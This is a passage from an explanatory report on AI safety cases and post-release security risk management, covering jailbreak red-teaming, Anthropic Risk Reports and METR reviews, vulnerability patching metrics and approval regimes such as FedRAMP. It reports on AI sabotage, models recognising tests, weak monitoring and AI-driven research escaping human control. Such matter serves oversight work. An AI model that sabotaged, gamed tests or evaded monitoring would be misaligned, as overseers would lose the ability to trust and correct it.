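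The red team keeps working after the release. It looks for jailbreaks online and may buy them on the dark web, and the developer adds its new results to the calculation. If the team finds a technique that moves the model from the second row to the third, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose that period arbitrarily, but they tested it by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, a developer that acted within a month would have been in time. The annual risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices needed time to turn the model's help into a successful attack.

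Much of the reassurance comes from that delay, which may not exist for hacking. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify if a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits against a browser. A criminal with a jailbroken model of that strength could do a lot of damage within a month. A version of this safety case for hacking would therefore need a response time of hours or days, or safeguards that do not depend on a quick response, such as limits on who gets access.

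Hackers also make many kinds of requests, most of which honest programmers make too, so it is hard to write a representative set. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with requests that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that people who can't get those answered won't get the rest answered either. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic values for the inputs it doesn't know, but values that are too pessimistic will cause repeated false alarms.

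### Attackers who adapt

Security engineers write similar documents, called security assurance cases, to support claims such as "outsiders cannot read this database". Since attackers look for the weakest point, any assumption in such a document may become a target. A good record is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a bridge. A year without a known jailbreak may mean that the safeguards are strong, that no capable person tried to break them, or that somebody succeeded and kept quiet.

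Clymer and colleagues address part of this problem through their choice of red team. The testers should be more competent on average than the novices they represent, and have at least the same resources and information. They should be paid large sums for success and own no shares in the company. The developer may use the testers' prompts only for the same routine patching it does after release. If it trained the safeguards more heavily on those prompts, they might become good at stopping only these testers.

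The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, even after a jailbreak becomes public. But criminals who hear that a model has become easy to misuse are likely to switch to it. In the invented example, twice as many attempts would double every figure in the last column, on top of the damage from the jailbreak. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

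### Evidence that reopens the case

Somebody has to notice when a safety case stops being true. In most industries, engineers write most of the document before a system goes into service and revise it by hand, which is slow and expensive. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for AI models. It uses safety performance indicators, an idea borrowed from the self-driving car industry. Each indicator is a measurement with a set limit, tied to a particular claim. If a measurement goes past its limit, the software marks the claim and everything that rests on it as in doubt, and people review that part of the argument. The researchers demonstrate the method on the hacking template of Goemans and colleagues.

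For the hospital example, the company could track how long testers need to find a jailbreak, how long it takes to block a published one, and what share of requests the classifiers check. The last of these is worth measuring because gaps can go unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone undetected for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report. Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them. Anthropic's experience suggests that this claim also needs a measurement.

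Automatic review does not establish that the original argument was sound, as Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer never thought of a certain kind of attack, the safety case contains no claim about it and the software has nothing to check.

### Criticism from safety engineering

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case over the preceding years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire, but the people who prepared it had missed them. They assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as a paper exercise and left many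 of the hazards they had identified unresolved.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, leading them to look for evidence of safety and overlook signs of danger. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. She also points out that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

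Supporters of safety cases can reply that confirmation bias affects any company that wants to release its own product, whether or not it writes its argument down. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack, and requiring defeaters makes the writers spend some of their time arguing against their own case. The two approaches are also compatible. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers use established hazard analyses to check their list of risks, and one of the methods they name, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is Leveson's own. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

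These replies are reasonable, but they depend on somebody outside the team looking for faults in the document. Otherwise, an author can list only weak defeaters and answer them all. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Leveson's point about evidence also applies to AI, where safety cases are too new for anyone to know whether developers that write them cause less harm.

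### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Report is probably the closest thing to a safety case that an AI developer now publishes regularly. In a 2025 pilot, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own initiative. Regular reports followed in February and August 2026. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, the company may underestimate how often models recognise that they are being tested.

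Under Anthropic's policy, each report must assess all the company's publicly available models together, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automated research, and describe any noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the previous report. A new release does not automatically require a new report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it. For a much riskier model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of recognising the risk.

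In a progress report of June 2026, METR also considered periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its release. This makes sense for misalignment, because a model that helps to write the company's code and train its successors could do harm months before any customer uses it, and a check at release would come too late. Periodic assessment is less well suited to misuse by customers, because a release can change that risk overnight. A fixed interval of three to six months is long compared with the four weeks OpenAI took to assess and release Astra. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to cover four threats, which do not include hacking by customers.

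Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The company must obtain an external review if a report covers models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also require a review of any report, though that review may stay private. METR has reviewed parts of several reports, and its published reviews are the best available test of whether the reports do more than confirm the company's existing beliefs.

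METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the new rating was probably right, but mainly because the models still had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

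The reviewers accepted the conclusion largely because of an inability argument, the part of the case that will stop holding as models improve. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer review might have judged the safeguards more or less favourably. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

METR has also reviewed what the reports say about the risk that AI could automate research and speed up its own development too much for people to control. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible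 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Leveson would expect a company to miss objections like these on its own.

Readers have a harder time checking the reviewers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

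Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, doubts that checking safety cases is the right job for outsiders at present. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. This approach suits misalignment, which researchers do not yet know how to measure, better than misuse, where they can at least count the hours a tester needs to find a jailbreak. But full publication is more dangerous for misuse, because a detailed record of how testers got past a model's safeguards would let other scientists check the safety case but also show criminals how to do the same.

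## How security teams manage risk after release

Security teams face the same conflict over publication whenever somebody finds a vulnerability, because details that help a programmer fix a flaw also help a criminal use it. The finder therefore tells the software's maintainers privately, the maintainers write a patch, and the public gets the details later. Meanwhile, the software usually stays in use, and the team has to decide which flaw to fix next and how fast.

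### One flaw from discovery to attack

In 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude to find a serious flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, according to the maintainers' advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97*. The flaw allowed SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into an ordinary web request. Anyone on the internet could use it to read a site's database without logging in. The database held an administrator's key that programs use to edit the site, so an attacker could soon rewrite the pages too.

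Carlini reported the flaw to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual convention, under which finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, they hold back the details for about another 45 days to give users time to install it. Maintainers can move faster if they choose. The Ghost flaw became public on 19 February, and a day later its entry in the CVE catalogue, which gives each known vulnerability a standard number, listed version 6.19.1 as the fix.

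CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw within 15 hours of that entry. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026), CISA knew of no attacks but found that an attacker could automate every step and would gain total control. The maintainers suggested a filter to block suspicious requests for people who could not update at once, though it might also break a legitimate feature.

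The people who ran each site had to install the update themselves, and many did not. On 7 May, eleven weeks after the disclosure, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin noticed tampered pages while investigating a break-in at a customer, according to HEAL Security's *Hackers Exploit Ghost CMS CVE-2026-26980 to Poison 700 Websites With ClickFix Malware*. Attackers had stolen administrators' keys and added malicious code that ran in visitors' browsers. The researchers eventually found more than 700 affected domains, as they reported in QiAnXin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks*. At least two groups were involved, and some sites received malicious code from both within a day.

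An owner who updated at that point fixed the flaw but still had to replace the stolen key and clean the pages. Afterwards, the owner should review why the update took so long to arrive, and the maintainers should look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. The defenders had found the flaw first and had a patch ready before anyone reported an attack. They lost that advantage during installation, which neither Anthropic nor Ghost's developers had much control over.

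### What the scores measure

A large organisation may have thousands of unpatched flaws at once, so it needs a way to rank them. Three measures are in common use, and they gave quite different results for the Ghost flaw.

| Measure | What it measures | Result for the Ghost flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage that could do | 9.4 or 7.5 out of 10, depending on the assessor |
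| EPSS | The estimated chance that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days | 71 per cent on 16 November 2026 |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws | Whether CISA has reliable evidence that somebody has tried to exploit it | Not listed on 21 September 2026 |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures severity. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether a victim has to click on something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. For the Ghost flaw, the score is the sum of two parts:

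GitHub's assessment: 3.9 (ease of exploitation) + 5.5 (impact) = 9.4

US National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.

The assessors agreed that the attack was easy and would expose everything in the database. GitHub added that an attacker could alter data and disrupt the site, while the national database counted only the ability to read data. Both assessments are defensible, since the flaw itself only lets an attacker read data, but that data includes the key. GitHub's assessment made the flaw "critical", which starts at 9.0, and the national database's made it "high". A hypothetical company that fixes critical flaws within seven days and high ones within 30 would have 23 more days to fix it under the lower rating.

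CVSS does not consider whether anybody is using the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to fill that gap with a statistical forecast of exploitation, which changes as new evidence comes in. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of 16 per cent for the Ghost flaw, already higher than the estimates for 97 per cent of known flaws, because attackers never exploit most of them. By September, four months after the attacks became public, the estimate had reached 70 per cent.

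CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws only after there is reliable evidence of exploitation. Each flaw must also have a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that a failed attack counts as exploitation, even against a decoy computer, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration does not. These rules keep the list short and credible, but it can lag behind events. CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of learning about exploitation. However, its entry in the Ghost record still lists exploitation as "none", as it did in February, even though the entry links to QiAnXin's report of the attacks.

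In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* ordered federal agencies to fix flaws in the catalogue within two weeks if they were numbered in 2021 or later, and within six months if they were numbered earlier. CISA could shorten these deadlines for grave risks. It reasoned that attackers had used less than 4 per cent of known vulnerabilities and often combined several flaws with modest severity scores, so a team that fixed flaws rated critical first could spend its time on the wrong ones.

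When a flaw crosses any of these security thresholds, someone has to test a patch, schedule an update or isolate a machine within a set time. OpenAI's High and Critical levels hold back a release, whereas a CVSS score of 9.4 did not oblige Ghost's developers to withdraw their program, and no agency has to prove that software is free of critical flaws before using it. Under the 2021 directive, an agency that could not fix a listed flaw in time had to take the affected system off its network, but this applied only to that agency's system, not to every copy of the product.

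### Exposure windows

The deadlines exist to shorten the exposure window, the time from when attackers can use a flaw until a fix is in place where it matters. A simple model shows what a shorter window is worth:

expected yearly harm = flaws attackers find × exposure window in days × harm per day.

A company that cannot eliminate its security flaws can still prevent most of the damage by closing them faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers find 12 usable flaws a year in a company's systems, that each stays open for 10 days, and that an open flaw costs $50,000 a day. The expected harm is 12 × 10 × $50,000 = $6 million a year. If the company closes each flaw in two days instead, the harm falls to $1.2 million, even though attackers find just as many flaws.

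The window has two parts, which call for different kinds of work. Time to detect runs from the start of an attack until somebody notices it, and time to repair runs from then until the fix is in place. If a ten-day window consists of six days to detect and four to repair, halving the repair time shortens it to eight days, while halving the detection time shortens it to seven. For a flaw like the one in Ghost, which its maintainers announced along with a patch, detection matters less at first, and most of the delay comes from installing the update. Detection becomes important again once somebody has broken in.

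Security teams "assume breach", planning as though an attacker were already inside. They limit what each account can reach, keep detailed logs and search for intruders without waiting for an alarm. CISA (2026) made part of this compulsory in June 2026. For the most dangerous flaws, US agencies must now check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. CISA was vague about what the check involves. The security advisory firm IANS predicts in *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) that it will mostly mean searching logs for known traces of attacks, which would miss an intruder who left none.

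The model assumes that harm per day is bounded, that somebody notices the abuse, and that a fix arrives, since without one the window never closes. It also assumes that harm is spread evenly over time, which is seldom true of real attacks. If a thief can copy a whole database in the first hour, a two-day window is hardly better than a ten-day one, and no patch will bring the data back. The calculation is much more reliable for damage that builds up gradually, as when a tampered website infects more visitors each day.

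### How fast attackers and defenders move

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report is probably the most widely used source of figures on real break-ins. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. For the first time in the report's 19-year history, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability more often than by using stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, wrote in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) that attackers can now compromise systems within hours, where they used to need months.

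Organisations have become slower to fix security flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports Verizon figures that CISA officials quoted in June. In 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The typical time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. This is partly because organisations have more flaws to fix. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that the median organisation in Verizon's data had about 50 per cent more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than a year earlier.

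Forty-three days is a long time compared with how quickly attackers have acted in the past. When CISA set up its list, it reported that attackers had used half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. Those figures are several years old and cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. If the pattern still holds, attackers start using most of these flaws before the typical repair is finished.

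These numbers do not measure the effect of AI. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Their data end in October 2025, so organisations were already falling behind on patching several months before Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest hacking models, to outside defenders.

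### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

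Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on the same dashboard.

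| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. The other 31,590 had not been reviewed, a step Anthropic describes as the slowest in the process. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these directly to maintainers, partly because some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, so the reported total may include false alarms.

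The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. On average, maintainers received about 21 new reports and released about three fixes each day over that period. A released fix protects only users who install it, as the Ghost attacks showed.

In May, Anthropic explained the low number of patches by noting that most reports were less than 90 days old and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may not notice. The first reason is now weaker, because all of those reports were more than 90 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 per cent of those flaws. The true share could be slightly higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals, or much lower, because many of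 the patches must have been for later reports.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for instance because nobody can reach the faulty code. Severity is less certain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the dashboard showed 421.

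In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security technologist Bruce Schneier complained about the May figures, saying that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes the details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, which answers part of the complaint. The discrepancies make the totals hard to audit but do not change the main finding. Garrity and Anthropic agree that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws still takes a great deal of human work.

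### More flaws for both sides

The shortage of people is worst in open-source projects. Several maintainers told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from others. The Center for Internet Security says the same kind of backlog led to the closure of programmes that pay outsiders for bug reports, including one run by cURL, a widely used download tool.

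Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they did not have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. Nobody has shown that the two sets of flaws were equally hard to fix, but the comparison suggests that AI can speed up repair where one organisation controls the code. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in June that AI can also help to rank flaws, test fixes and deploy them faster. He argued in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that such help would become essential as AI automated the search for flaws.

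Attackers get the same help with finding flaws and do not have to wait for maintainers. Meserole expects small water companies, hospitals and local governments to suffer most. Skilled criminals might once have ignored them as not worth the effort, but automation makes each attack easier. In the exposure-window model, this raises the number of flaws that attackers find and can use. If the invented company cuts its window from ten days to two, but attackers find 60 flaws a year instead of 12, the expected harm is 60 × 2 × $50,000 = $6 million, the same as before. If the number of patches also overwhelms its staff and the window grows to 15 days, the expected harm rises to $45 million.

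Defenders can also reduce risk by finding and fixing flaws early, but each fix has to reach users before attackers find the same flaw or work it out from the patch. In Computer Weekly's *AI won't break your security, but your governance might*, consultant Chris Atkinson reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Atkinson thinks many will struggle because their procedures for approving changes assume far fewer updates.

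### Three days for the most urgent flaws

In June 2026 CISA replaced its 2021 deadlines with a system meant to cope with this volume. One reason it gave was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets four questions for each flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether an attacker would gain total or only partial control.

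Each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers has a deadline. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions, and it must also look for signs of a break-in. Less urgent combinations get 14 or 60 days, and the least urgent can wait until the system's next upgrade, according to *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal*, a summary by the security company Synack. The deadline changes with the facts, so a flaw can become urgent overnight if CISA adds it to the list.

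CISA had not listed the Ghost flaw as exploited, so the 2021 directive set no deadline for fixing it. Under the new system, an agency with a public Ghost site would have had three days to fix it, starting in February, more than two months before QiAnXin noticed the attacks. The extra questions would have led to that deadline because the flaw was exposed, was easy to exploit automatically and gave attackers total control.

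CISA can set three-day deadlines for some flaws because it allows more time for others. At one large agency it studied, only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list and now works for a security company, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The new deadlines include weekends and holidays, and IANS says they are shorter than those of most mature companies. In industrial plants, rushing an update is also risky because it can interrupt service.

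Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They also noted that the guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. A three-day deadline to install a fix does not help against zero-days like those Astra found in testing.

Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. The same date applies to companies that sell cloud services to the government through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies those services. FedRAMP (2026) told them that the monthly scans most of them relied on were no longer enough. Providers that need more time can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the new rules.

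## Approval gates within security engineering

Security engineers spend most of their time finding and fixing flaws, but they also work with many approval gates. Some gates control the sale of a product, and others control when a team may switch on a system or release new software. FedRAMP is a gate as well as a repair programme because it can revoke a company's certification, and a company that loses its certification can lose its federal customers.

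Every patch changes an approved product, so an approval gate needs a rule for handling changes. If the original approval does not cover the patched version, a cautious owner has to choose between keeping the approved version with its known flaw and installing a fix that has not been approved.

### Common Criteria certifies one version

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer first states what the product should protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory then studies the design, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. The depth of this evaluation depends on the level of assurance the manufacturer wants. A certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate that names the exact version and configuration of the product.

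A patch creates a different version of the product, so the manufacturer traditionally has to describe the change and its effect on security to the certification body. If the change is minor, the body can extend the certificate without new tests. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. Until then the patched product is uncertified, even if it is safer than the certified one, and a customer whose contract requires a certified product has a reason to leave a known vulnerability unpatched. The think tank interface described security assessment in general as relatively static, slow and costly, and mostly relevant to government purchasing and the financial industry.

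In 2019 the testing company jtsec proposed in *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* that laboratories also evaluate how securely a manufacturer develops and distributes its updates, and whether the product can install them safely. Certification bodies would then give priority to products that had passed both checks. An official extension to the standard followed in 2023. It covers the first version of the product and the manufacturer's processes, but includes no tests of the final, patched product (ISO/IEC, 2023).

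Suppose a laboratory has evaluated version 5.0 of a firewall together with its maker's patching process. When the maker releases version 5.0.1 to fix a flaw, the certification body already knows how the maker writes and tests its patches, so it has grounds to accept the new version quickly. It does not have to, because the extension describes options for handling patched products but leaves their use to each certification scheme, according to the Swedish standards institute's summary (SIS, 2024).

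Trusting the process also has risks. A company can let its testing slip after the laboratory has left, and even a careful company can introduce a new flaw while removing an old one. But under the older approach, customers had exact knowledge of a version they should have stopped using.

### Authorisation to operate at the Pentagon

In the US government, a senior official has to accept the risk of a computer system before it goes into use, a decision called an authorisation to operate. The official relies on a file that lists the system's protections, the results of tests on them and its remaining weaknesses. The authorisation traditionally lasted up to three years, and a significant change could reopen it sooner.

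FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate that a first authorisation takes six months to three years. The longest waits therefore match the length of the authorisation itself. The delay also raises operating costs, sometimes by more than $1.5 million per system. According to MeriTalk, many defence agencies called authorisation the longest step in developing and deploying software.

In February 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) set out an alternative for its best-run teams, the continuous authorisation to operate. To qualify, a team must monitor its protections constantly, be able to respond to attacks in real time and build software by an approved method. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* cover the team's skills, its processes and the platform it works on, so officials need not judge each release separately. The authorisation does not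 expire as long as the system stays secure enough. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon can revoke it at any time if monitoring shows that security has slipped.

Continuous authorisation keeps the original approval gate and changes only the requirements for renewal, so a new team must still get through the slow process before it can benefit from the fast one.

The Pentagon tried to speed up its whole approval process in 2025. In April its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, announced a fast track that would use AI tools to shorten approvals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*. In September the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced a new framework to replace "snapshot in time" assessments. The framework covers a system from design to operation, with automated monitoring from the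 day of deployment. An official chart, the *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, also includes partial approval, in which security staff connect a system to the military network but isolate it and review its risks further.

Partial approval is a useful addition, because an official who can only say yes or no will be tempted to approve a system that people urgently need. It is less clear how much the rest has changed. The department's announcement included no figures for time saved or break-ins prevented, and its online library still includes the instruction for the old framework, in a list that uses the Department of War name.

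The latest change adds a small approval gate to the fast process. An instruction on *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, encourages Pentagon teams to write software with AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must treat all AI-written code as unverified and put it through the same security tests as other code.

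Requiring human approval for critical patches is sensible for code such as password checks, where a bad patch could let anyone in. It could also create a backlog, since a team that uses AI to write hundreds of patches a week will need people to read the critical ones. Human review was already the slowest step in Anthropic's search for open-source flaws.

### How FedRAMP sorts changes by size

FedRAMP checks cloud services on behalf of many agencies, although each agency still decides whether to use a service. Providers used to need the government's permission to make a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this requirement one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for government customers. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting providers notify their customers instead.

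The rules it published in June, described in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes by how much they alter the service.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Installing ordinary security patches | Nothing beyond keeping records |
| Adaptive | A software update with complicated steps or known side effects | Notify customers within 10 business days of finishing |
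| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result |
| Change of certification class | Seeking a different class of certification | Undergo a new assessment |

In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change immediately and complete the paperwork and assessment afterwards. Providers in good standing can repair their services without asking first, but FedRAMP can require advance approval from a provider under a corrective action plan.

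Providers classify their own changes, which gives them a reason to call a large change a small one. FedRAMP can ask for their records but will usually see them after the change has been made. Small changes can also do great damage. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include updates to the signatures that security software uses to recognise attacks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update of a similar kind, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Requiring outside approval for every such update would have been far too slow, since these updates are meant to stop new attacks. A better protection is to send each update to a few machines first and withdraw it automatically if they fail.

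FedRAMP's original approval has had more serious problems. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, Dudley and Burke (2026) investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. In late 2024, after years of asking how Microsoft protected data as it moved between servers, the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway. The government also relies partly on outside assessors whom the cloud companies choose and pay.

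This case is evidence against approval gates when few people are willing to refuse approval, but it hardly supports relying on patching alone. An agency does not learn from patches how a provider protects its data, and if the provider cannot explain this before the sale, the agency has less power to insist on an answer afterwards.

FedRAMP has responded to such problems by asking for less paperwork and more measurement. Its new certification, 20x, became widely available in June 2026. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a provider in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, to check the state of its machines at least every three days, compared with once a month under the older certification, Rev5. The provider must also treat any breakdown in its own process for finding flaws as a vulnerability. The rules advise providers not to switch on new machines that contain flaws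 attackers are known to have exploited, which adds a small approval gate to routine repair work.

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* abolishes the old plans for fixing weaknesses by a set date, on the grounds that providers mostly used them to tolerate the weaknesses. Providers must now keep a list of the weaknesses they have accepted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), they must also submit quarterly reports and announce some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes.

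The change will take a few years. The new rules bind existing certificate holders from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under Rev5. Existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. There is little experience to judge the 20x process by, because the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process in Class C only in November 2026 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

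Some companies complained that they lacked the resources to deal with exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). On this view, a company must be able to repair flaws quickly to be allowed to sell to agencies at all.

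### Lifetime maintenance and the Cyber Resilience Act

The same idea has a longer history in the regulation of consumer goods. *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017) reports on a project for the European Commission about how putting computers in everything affects safety regulation. The European Union already regulated the safety of cars, medical devices, household appliances and toys, largely by requiring manufacturers to show that a product was safe before they sold it.

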